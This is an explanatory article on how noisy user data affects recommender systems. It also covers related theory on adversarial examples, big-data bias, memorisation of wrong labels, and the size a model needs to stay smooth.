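# Input noise in machine learning and the limits of consumer recommender systems

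## What counts as noise, and where does it enter a recommender?

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will like, or will choose next, from a catalogue too large to look through. Shops, streaming services and news sites use them. Most are machine learning models that find patterns in the recorded behaviour of many users and apply those patterns to each user. The records are imperfect, and a small change in a model's input can change its output. People discussing this problem often conflate whether a prediction is accurate, whether it is stable, and whether the data could have supported a better one.

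Suppose a woman who listens mostly to jazz plays songs from animated films for her four-year-old nephew when he stays for the weekend. On Monday, her music service suggests more of them. Her listening history is accurate, but the service wrongly infers that she likes the songs because she played them. Noise, in this sense, is any difference between what the system records and what it uses that record to measure.

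In *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), a Spotify engineer explains that the company's systems had treated everything a listener streamed as representative of that person's taste. This assumption failed for people who used music to sleep or exercise, played it for others, or shared an account. More than 30% of the engineer's listening history was sleep music, so the weekly discovery playlist filled with drowsy piano music. In February 2023 Spotify added a button that removes a playlist from the "taste profile", its name for its interpretation of what a user likes. According to Engadget's *Spotify can now exclude your kids' music taste from recommendations*, Spotify later added a switch to exclude children's and family music, which still counts unless the user opts out.

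The way the button works helps define noise. Plays from an excluded playlist stop counting, but plays of the same track from anywhere else still count, so noise is a property of the play rather than the song. The Recently Played list keeps the excluded plays because it is meant to show what was played, so the same record can be noise for one purpose and correct for another.

### Filling in a table

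Collaborative filtering, the most common approach, predicts one user's preferences from the recorded behaviour of many users. The ratings below are invented, but the films come from Google's course page *Collaborative filtering*, which works through a similar example with five films.

| | Shrek | The Triplets of Belleville | The Dark Knight Rises | Memento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
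| Ben | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | ? | 2 | 2 |

One way to fill Dev's empty cell is to look for the user most like him, Chloe, who gave the film 5 stars. Matrix factorisation instead gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, and multiplies the user's list by the film's to get a score.

Two numbers are enough to describe each film in this example. The first runs from −1 for animation to +1 for live action, and the second from −1 for a blockbuster to +1 for an arthouse film. *The Triplets of Belleville*, an animated arthouse film, gets (−1, +1). Dev's three known ratings fit the pair (−1, 0), which means he likes animation and has no preference between blockbusters and arthouse films. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives (−1 × −1) + (0 × 1) = 1. Adding this to 3, the middle of the scale, gives a predicted rating of 4 stars.

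*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes how a system learns the film numbers from known ratings, so nobody has to supply them by hand. The system predicts a known rating, measures the error, and adjusts the user's list and the film's list slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over all the known ratings. It minimises the sum of (r − p·q)² over those ratings, where r is the rating, p the user's list and q the film's, plus a penalty λ(|p|² + |q|²) on large numbers. The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, which is matching the quirks of the known ratings so closely that predictions for the unknown ones get worse. A typical model uses 20 to 100 numbers per item. Some measure something obvious, such as comedy against drama, and others have no interpretation.

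In this arithmetic, one wrong rating can distort the prediction for a different film. If Dev meant to give *The Dark Knight Rises* 2 stars but pressed 4, and the film numbers stay fixed, the pair that fits his ratings becomes (0, −1), and the prediction for *The Triplets of Belleville* drops from 4 stars to 2. Dev has only three ratings, so each one strongly affects his predictions. In a real system, the film numbers also come from everyone's ratings, so other people's mistakes can affect his predictions too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) also note in *Towards Robust Recommendation* that in collaborative filtering generally, anyone's actions can affect what someone else sees.

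### Ratings, clicks and sequences

Star ratings are explicit feedback, in which users state a preference. Most services have far more implicit feedback, in which preferences are inferred from behaviour such as clicks, plays, skips and purchases. According to *Implicit data and collaborative filtering* (2013), Spotify's table held the number of times each user had played each track. Such a table has no empty cells, because a track the user never played has a count of zero.

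A zero is hard to interpret, however. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone, and note that a person may skip a show because they dislike it, have never heard of it, or were out. A positive count is also ambiguous, because people buy gifts, leave the television on the same channel after their programme ends, and fall asleep in front of it. A false-positive interaction is a click, play or purchase that the system records as a sign of liking when the user did not like the item.

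A higher viewing count doesn't mean a stronger preference. Someone may watch their favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week. Hu and colleagues therefore split each record into a preference and a confidence in that preference. Preference is 1 if the person watched the show and 0 if not. Confidence is 1 + αr, where r is the number of full viewings and α is a constant that they set at 40. A show never watched gets a confidence of 1, one viewing gives 41, and ten viewings give 401. They reason that a single event may be chance, while a repeated one is more likely to reflect opinion. This works for accidental clicks but fails for sleep music, which some people play more than anything else.

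Counts also discard order. A sequential recommender predicts a user's next item from the ordered history of earlier ones, so a listener who has just played three piano pieces may get a fourth even if most of last year's listening was funk. This lets the system adapt quickly to a change of mood, but it also means that a recent stray play can affect recommendations immediately.

### Scoring the predictions

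To test a recommender, researchers hide some of the records, train the model on the rest, and check its predictions against the hidden records. The usual score for ratings is root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of an error in rating points, with large errors weighted more. For ranked lists, the common scores are based on whether the items a user chose appear among the first K recommendations.

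| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Typical rating error | Predictions 4, 3, 5 against ratings 5, 3, 3: √((1 + 0 + 4) / 3) = 1.29 |
| Hit@5 | Share of users with at least one chosen item in the first five | Three users out of four: 3 / 4 = 0.75 |
| Recall@5 | Share of a user's chosen items that appear in the first five | Two items out of four: 2 / 4 = 0.5 |
| NDCG@5 | As above, with more credit for high positions | One chosen item, in third place: 1 / log₂(3 + 1) = 0.5; in first place it would be 1 |

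With several chosen items, NDCG adds up the credit for each and divides by the highest total that any ordering could earn.

Lower is better for RMSE, and higher is better for the other three. All four measure a recommender's output against the hidden records as if those records were the truth. That is a strong assumption for implicit feedback because, as Hu and colleagues point out, two programmes may be on at the same time, and a viewer's choice of one reveals little about their opinion of the other.

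### Where the noise sits

The nephew's songs can do damage in three places. If they are in the training records, they shift the numbers that the model learns for the aunt and, very slightly, those for the songs. They may also be in the history that the system reads when it makes a recommendation. A sequential recommender that looks at the last fifty plays will then respond to them on Monday morning, even if its training finished months earlier. In systems that take typed or spoken requests, a misspelt or badly worded request enters at this same point.

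They may also turn up in the held-out records, the hidden part of the data used to grade the model. There they change the model's score but not its recommendations. If one of the hidden plays is a song from an animated film, a model that correctly suggests jazz for the aunt loses a point, while a model that suggests cartoon songs gains one. Cleaning the training data does not fix this, and can lower the measured score of a model that has become better at finding what people like.

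Research has concentrated on the first of these places. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, restrict their survey to disturbances of the training data, partly because many collaborative filtering models cannot respond to new users or items until someone updates them. Their wider scheme includes an evaluation phase, which concerns whether results hold up across metrics and test conditions, a separate problem from incorrect labels in the test data.

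### Accident, habit and intent

Some errors scatter in both directions. A user gives a film 4 stars today and would have given it 3 last week. Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of these errors. If single ratings are typically off by half a star at random, the mean of 100 independent ratings is typically off by a twentieth of a star. This helps in estimating how good a film is overall, but much less in estimating what one person thinks of it, because most people rate a film once.

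Systematic error skews data in one direction, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. Sometimes a model can measure the error and subtract it. Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe, a critical user who rates films 0.3 stars below average. If the average over all films is 3.7 and *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, a first estimate of Joe's rating is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. The model can make this correction because other people have rated the same films, so it can compare Joe's ratings with theirs. No similar comparison reveals the error in the aunt's data if her nephew comes every Saturday, because her play counts look just like those of a woman who loves cartoon songs. Under the confidence formula for television, a year of weekly plays of one song would score 1 + 40 × 52 = 2,081, against 41 for a song she chose once for herself.

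Noise can also be divided by intent. In *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering*, Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues (2025) credit O'Mahony and colleagues (2006) with dividing noise into natural and malicious. Natural noise is unintended error in user data, such as an inconsistent rating or an accidental click. Malicious noise is false data that someone plants to change what a system recommends, for instance through fake accounts that all praise one product. Natural noise may be random or systematic, but malicious noise is usually systematic because it is meant to move a particular item up or down.

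An unusual record is not always noise. Hawat and colleagues distinguish noise from outside influences that change how a user feels, and from serendipity, which is an unplanned but welcome find. The aunt may discover that she likes one of the songs. Her first play of it would look the same as the plays she put on for the child, so a filter that deleted everything out of character would delete it too.

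### Accuracy, robustness and stability

Accuracy is how close predictions come to the truth. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its data are noisy, and stability is how little its outputs change when its data change slightly, whether or not those outputs are accurate. The literature sometimes conflates robustness and stability. Zhang and colleagues describe robustness as the ability to give stable recommendations from partly damaged data, but they formally define a system as robust if retraining it on data altered by up to a chosen amount changes its test performance by no more than a chosen tolerance.

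An invented example shows the difference. Dev has two films left to see and would give each 4 stars. Three models each predict his ratings twice, first with correct training data and then with one record changed.

| Model | Predictions before | Predictions after | RMSE before | RMSE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B | 5 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

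Model A is the most accurate on correct data and the worst on altered data, so it is neither robust nor stable. Model B is robust because its accuracy stays exactly the same, but it is not stable, because the film at the top of Dev's list changes. A developer who tracked only the RMSE would miss that change. Model C's predictions don't change, so it is both stable and robust, but it is the least accurate of the three on correct data. Because the truth is known in this example, we can tell that C's error comes from the model. With real users, the same error might come from a poor model or from records too inconsistent to support a better one, and a developer couldn't tell which from the score alone.

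Adomavicius and Zhang, in *Iterative Smoothing Technique for Improving Stability of Recommender Systems*, use a narrower test of stability. They train a model, add some of its own predictions to the data as if users had submitted them, retrain, and measure how much the remaining predictions change. A rule that predicts each user's own average for every film is perfectly stable under this test, because adding copies of an average doesn't change it. More sophisticated algorithms are usually more accurate than that rule. The test is mild because none of the new data contradicts the model. A wrong rating changes even a simple average. Dev's three ratings of 4, 2 and 2 average 2.67, and his mistake of entering a 2 as a 4 raises the average to 3.33.

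## Why can a small change in the input alter a prediction?

Dev's average rose by two thirds of a star because one of his three ratings was badly wrong. In a model with thousands of inputs, changing every input by an amount too small to notice can also alter the prediction, because the changes can add up. Most research on this is about image classifiers, which use the brightness values of a picture to give it a label such as "cat". Images suit this research because a researcher can change each value by an exact amount and then check whether a person would notice.

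### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and predicts "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, and each input moves up or down by a small amount ε. If every input moves in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by d × ε. If the directions are random, most of the movements cancel, and the score typically changes by only √d × ε. The table uses ε = 0.001. Its last row is for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has three brightness values per pixel.

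| Number of inputs | Worst-case change | Typical random change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 150,528 | 151 | 0.39 | 388 |

Whether a fall of 10 matters depends on how large the score was. If 10,000 inputs are each about 1 in size and their signs are unrelated to the weights, the products largely cancel too, and a typical score is about 100. Moving every input by 0.01 against the score would then reduce it to zero, while random movements of that size would change it by about 1. If every input had the same sign as its weight, however, the score would be 10,000, and each input would have to change by its full size to bring it to zero. Having many inputs therefore makes a model fragile only if its answer also depends on a small surplus spread across them. Unequal weights also narrow the gap between the worst-case change and a random one, and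 the gap is small if one weight is far larger than the rest.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this calculation to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Earlier explanations had blamed the high non-linearity of neural networks, but the calculation shows that a linear model with enough inputs is vulnerable too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still calls it the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents, although later measurements have complicated this explanation for neural networks.

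### Flat and curved boundaries

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two answers tie. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat, and an input's distance from it is the absolute value of the score divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With a score of 100 and 10,000 weights of ±1, the distance is 100 / 100 = 1. Moving that distance by changing all 10,000 input values equally changes each by 0.01, as in the example above.

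Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so the same scaling may not hold for them. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that it does hold if the curvature is small enough. In that case, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is on the order of √d times the shortest distance. If an attacker can use only combinations of m randomly chosen directions, the shortest distance available to them is about √(d/m) times the shortest distance overall. If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a change only about ten times as long as the smallest one that works.

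Their measure of curvature is based on the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. The ball can be any size if the boundary is flat, but it must be smaller where the boundary bends more sharply. In the 1% case, the theorem requires a radius at least 500 times the shortest distance to the boundary. For a single random direction, the requirement is much stricter because the radius must grow in proportion to d.

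Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and image dataset, using 1,000 images for each. On average, the measured distances were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones, for values of m as low as 1% of d. The comparison did not include single random directions, and the evidence for low curvature came from two-dimensional slices through the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the theory to other random changes, including rounding errors and noise that affects only a few inputs.

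### From noise errors to the nearest boundary

If a classifier mislabels some randomly noisy copies of an image, the boundary where its prediction changes can't be very far from that image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated the distance in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose the boundary is flat and the noise adds to each pixel value an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the prediction, and that component is also a normal draw with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A normal draw lands more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so if the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away. In general the distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where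 μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability μ.

The noise is much longer than 0.23 because every input adds to its length. A typical noise vector has length σ√d, which for a 224 by 224 colour image is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. The classifier's prediction therefore stays the same under 99% of random changes of length 39, but a well-chosen change about 170 times shorter alters it. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 alters each brightness value by 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. With three inputs instead of 150,528, the noise would have a length of only 0.17, slightly shorter than the well-chosen change.

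This calculation assumes that the classifier labels the clean image correctly, that the boundary is flat across the whole range of the noise, that the noise is independent and equally strong in every input, and that the correct label stays the same. To see how well real networks fit, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate on each test image, then used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes. Most images lay close to the flat-boundary prediction.

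Individual images can differ widely from this pattern. For one picture of a panda, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. One network, trained to resist attacks on images of handwritten digits, did not fit the pattern at all. It withstood small, deliberately chosen changes better but did no better under random noise.

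A related theorem needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a classifier has an error rate μ below one half under normal noise with standard deviation σ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. But the theorem applies to images that already contain noise, so it doesn't prove that the clean image is close to an error.

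### What later measurements changed

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and still found a gap between the effects of random and chosen changes. Its results for one network design on CIFAR-10 are typical. In the last row, adversarial training means training on images that an attack algorithm has altered.

| Training | Clean images labelled correctly | Correct answers that survive random noise of up to 0.03 per value | Images labelled correctly under the strongest attack |
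|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| On noisy images | 94.17% | 99.12% | about 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Ford and colleagues reported that training on noise gives moderate protection against attacks, but here it gives almost none. Part of the difference may be due to the strength of the attack. Another noise-based method in *PRBench* scored 33.45% against one common attack algorithm and zero against another, so an apparent gain can disappear under a stronger attack.

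The strictly linear explanation has less support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an exact way to find where a network's response changes slope along a line through an image. The linear explanation predicts no such changes between an image and its adversarial version, but the paper reports more of them in attack directions than in random directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature directly around CIFAR-10 images and also found more of it in attack directions. The flat-boundary formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary but describes its shape poorly where attacks cross it.

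Paiton and colleagues also tested an old idea that adversarial examples are rare, isolated points. They searched around each image for the shortest change that produced a wrong label, then the shortest at right angles to that one, and so on. For an ordinary network, they found about fifty such directions before the changes became visible to a person. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which contradicts that idea and rules out thin spikes in the boundary as the cause.

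In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that a small change can alter a prediction because the region of inputs a network assigns to each label is so large. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a CIFAR-10 network labelled with over 90% confidence, and estimated that those images varied in about 3,060 independent directions out of a possible 3,072. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change can move an image into the region for a wrong label. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, as expected under this explanation, although a correlation can't establish the cause. Even the most robust networks had regions of far higher dimension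 than real photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues add that after more than a decade of work, networks are still much easier to fool than human vision.

### Real but fragile patterns

Some accounts explain a model's sensitivity to small changes geometrically. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) instead traces it to the data, arguing that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. The paper calls a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change to each input. Ordinary training rewards every useful pattern, including those that are not robust.

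The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) used images with labels that look wrong. The researchers altered CIFAR-10 images imperceptibly so that a trained network gave each one a chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their proper labels. When the chosen labels were random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

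A small part of that 63.3% may come from traces of visible patterns that the alterations introduced. To address this, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which they gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, which only the invisible alterations can explain.

If models depend on patterns that are both fragile and useful, removing those patterns lowers accuracy, which fits the drop from 94.85% to 83.83% under adversarial training. If sensitivity were purely a flaw in the model, a better model could remove it without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues do not rule out other causes.

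It is open to dispute how real these patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image sets that contained only the fragile patterns and trained networks on them by several methods. On the Tiny-ImageNet collection, networks that learned from labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy they would have had with the original images, while networks that learned by removing noise from pictures, without labels, kept only 14.1%. With sets that contained only the robust patterns, the two kinds of network kept 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That weakens the claim that the patterns capture something general about the images, but a classifier that learns from labels will still use them.

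Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted, and suggest that these examples arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons. The features then overlap, so an attacker can change one feature a lot by changing many others slightly. Small changes add up here too, but across features inside the network rather than across input values. In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made the model easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody has a way to set the overlap directly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents overlap as sufficient but not necessary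 for vulnerability, and as a complement to the other explanations.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links overlap between features to fragile patterns. In a toy model with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to overlap. The strong features were 30 times larger by design, so it is unclear whether real networks separate strong from weak features so cleanly.

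### One wrong rating

In a recommender's input, typically one record is wrong by a lot, rather than all of a user's ratings being off by 0.001 stars. The useful quantity is therefore how much a single record influences the prediction.

For matrix factorisation this influence has an exact formula, as long as the numbers that describe the films stay fixed. Training then chooses the user's numbers p to minimise the squared errors on that user's ratings plus the penalty λ|p|². The solution is

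p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr,

where Q has one row of numbers for each film the user rated, r lists the ratings as distances from the middle of the scale, and I is the identity matrix. This is regularised least squares. The ratings enter it only through multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, so the linear calculation, which is an approximation for neural networks, is exact here.

In the simplest case, each film has a single number, equal to 1, and λ = 1. The user's number is then the sum of their n ratings divided by n + 1, which is also the prediction for every film. An error of two stars in one rating moves the prediction by 2 / (n + 1), which is 0.33 stars for a user with 5 ratings and 0.02 for a user with 100. Other users' ratings don't appear in the formula, so a larger dataset could change the result only by changing the film numbers.

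Random and coordinated changes also affect rating predictions differently. Random half-star errors in 100 ratings largely cancel, as they do in an average, but if all 100 ratings are half a star too high, the prediction rises by about half a star.

When each film is described by more than one number, the effect of a wrong rating depends on which film it is for. Without a penalty, Dev's mistaken 4 for *The Dark Knight Rises* lowered his predicted rating for *The Triplets of Belleville* from 4 stars to 2. With λ = 1, the prediction falls from 3.67 to 2.33, so the penalty reduces the drop by a third but also pulls the correct prediction towards the middle of the scale. The same two-star mistake on *Memento* would not have changed the prediction, because *Memento* is an arthouse film like *The Triplets of Belleville* but live action instead of animated, and in this example the two effects cancel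 exactly.

Real models use far more numbers per film, which gives each rating more influence. Part of an error in one rating passes into the prediction for a film with the same numbers as the misrated one. Averaged over a user's ratings, this share can be as high as k/n, where k is the number of factors and n is the number of ratings, provided n is at least k. With 50 factors and 100 ratings, the share can reach one half, so a two-star error could move the prediction by a whole star, compared with 0.02 stars in the one-factor case. A larger penalty lowers the share. Retraining the whole model would also change the films' numbers, which could increase or reduce the shift.

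### Near-ties

In the one-factor example, every prediction moves by the same amount, so the order of the films stays the same. The order can change when predictions start close together and move by different amounts. Suppose film A has the number 1 and a predicted rating of 4.000, while film B has the number 0.5, a higher average rating from other users, and a predicted rating of 3.995. If a two-star error lowers the user's number by 0.02, A drops to 3.980 and B to 3.985. B replaces A at the top of the list, although no prediction has moved by more than 0.02 stars.

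In a large catalogue, many films have nearly the same predicted rating. If 10,000 films had predictions spread evenly from 1 to 5 stars, neighbouring films would be 0.0004 stars apart, and a film that lost 0.02 stars while the others stayed the same would fall about 50 places. Real predictions tend to bunch in the middle and thin out at the top, so the first few places usually change less. But if a service shows only ten films, a film that slips from tenth place to eleventh is no longer shown.

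*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) separates estimating scores from sorting them. Averaging over models trained on different samples of the data can stabilise the scores, but if two scores are nearly equal, even a tiny remaining change can reverse their order.

Two items can swap places in a ranking without making the recommendations worse. A model that predicts 4.000 for one film and 3.995 for another gives almost no reason to prefer the first, and a user would probably be as happy with either. Campbell (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, accounts for this by measuring how much an item's rank changes when its own data change slightly. The measure identifies "dense regions" of similar items and allows swaps within them. Counting every swap as a failure would make a recommender look less stable than it is in practice.

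Exact ties can distort measured accuracy as well. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) examines systems that make suggestions for several people at once. The evaluation code left items with equal scores in their input order, which tended to put the hidden correct item first among them. This inflated metrics such as Hit@K. If the correct item always came first in the input, a model that gave every item the same score would get a perfect Hit@K.

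## Does more training data make predictions steadier?

New users give a service more ratings of its films but none from Dev, who has still rated only three. If single ratings have random half-star errors, a film's average is typically off by about 0.005 stars with 10,000 ratings and 0.0005 with a million. The typical error in Dev's own average is 0.5 / √3 = 0.29 stars in both cases, and it accounts for nearly all the error in a prediction that combines the two averages. Other users' ratings can improve the model's first guess about Dev and reduce its reliance on his three ratings, but only his own records show how he differs from that guess.

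### Large samples with a small bias

More ratings don't remove a systematic error, and one source of such error is who chooses to submit a rating. People who expect to enjoy a film are more likely to watch it, so its average rating probably overstates what all users would think of it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that this kind of selection causes in an average:

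error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the data cover, σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether the data include that person. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however opinions are distributed, but only if the recorded answers are true.

Suppose a service has a million users, and 10% of them rate a certain film. If the correlation ρ between users' opinions of the film and whether they rate it is 0.05, and the standard deviation σ of those opinions is one star, the average rating is wrong by 0.05 × √(0.9/0.1) × 1 = 0.15 stars. A random sample of 100,000 users would typically be wrong by 0.003 stars, and a random sample of just 44 would be about as accurate as the 100,000 volunteered ratings. If the service grows to 100 million users and 10% still rate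 the film, the error remains 0.15 stars, while the usual margin of error shrinks to a tenth. A developer who looked only at the sample size would become more confident in the same wrong number, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggest a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Nobody could have calculated ρ from the survey alone, because it contains no answers from people who didn't respond.

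### Noisy inputs flatten the slope

Meng's formula covers averages, but models also estimate relationships, and random errors can bias those estimates. Suppose a service predicts how much people will like a sequel from their ratings of the first film, with both measured as distances from the average. Let x be a person's true opinion of the first film, with variance 1, and let their opinion of the sequel be y = βx plus a part unrelated to x. The service has only the rating w = x + u, where u is an independent error with variance 0.25, or a standard deviation of half a star.

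The least-squares slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The error u is uncorrelated with y, so the covariance is still β. But u adds 0.25 to the variance of w, so the slope is β / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8β. More data brings the estimate closer to 0.8β rather than β. The factor 0.8 is the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variation that reflects real differences. Random errors in the ratings of the sequel don't shrink the slope, because they average out.

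The flatter slope understates how strongly the two opinions are related, but it is the right one for forecasting from equally noisy ratings. A person who rates the first film two stars above average probably likes it somewhat less than that, since high ratings tend to include a positive error. The table shows the mean squared error of the forecast for β = 1, excluding the part of y that no rating of the first film could predict.

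| Error variance of ratings when the model is in use | Best slope | Error with the best slope | Error with slope 0.8 | Error with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.25, as in training | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The learned slope is best only in the middle row. If many households start sharing accounts after training ends, their ratings become noisier and the model relies on them too heavily. More data from before the change would not help.

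### Memorised errors

Unlike a straight line, a large neural network can fit individual errors exactly, such as one person's mistaken rating. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard networks on them. A network with 1.65 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, reproduced 100% of the random labels but got 9.78% of the test images right, about the same as guessing. When trained on the correct labels with the same settings, it again scored 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.20% of about a million random labels.

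When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fit every label, and test errors rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the real patterns that remained and memorised the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is about 103,000 parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses why this is a problem for learning theory, which can't explain good test results by assuming that the network can fit only simple patterns.

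Networks tend to learn simple patterns first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different random starting points, each time with a single pass through the data. On real images of handwritten digits, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which suggests that the easy ones followed patterns common to many images. When they replaced the images with random noise, all examples were about equally hard.

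Arpit and colleagues also found that adding examples lengthened the time a network took to fit its training data completely. The increase was much larger when the data contained noise, because real images share patterns while each noisy one has to be memorised separately. More data can therefore limit memorisation if the size of the network and the training time stay fixed. According to the theory in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), deep networks with only linear layers, a simplified case, learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first and the noisy ones late. Some methods for finding bad records in recommender data rely on this order of learning.

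Better pretraining doesn't guarantee more resistance to wrong labels. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares networks pretrained on other images and then trained on chest X-rays. With clean labels, the newest network, DINOv3, had the best score, 90.3 against 86.4 for a network pretrained on ImageNet. With 40% label noise, DINOv3 came last. Its score for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell by 33.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the ImageNet network.

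### The price of a smooth fit

If two similar inputs have different labels because one label is wrong, a model that fits both must change its output sharply between them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculated how large a model must be to fit noisy data without such sharp changes. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. For n examples with d inputs each and a model with p parameters, L must be at least of the order of

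(ε / σ) × √(nd / p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known, and the model's mean squared training error is at least ε below it. Keeping L constant therefore takes on the order of nd parameters, whereas n are generally enough to fit the data. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs per image, nd is about 154 million.

The theorem has three conditions:

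- The labels contain some noise, so σ² is above zero.
- The model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L must take one of these two values on at most about exp(−d/L²) of the inputs. The chance that it matches all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a fair chance of matching the labels.

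With a fixed model size, more data makes this bound worse. If the model still fits the noise equally well, four times as many examples double the smallest possible L. Bubeck and Sellke mention that one can avoid this by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. The bound also doesn't apply to a matrix factorisation whose penalty keeps it from fitting the errors in the ratings.

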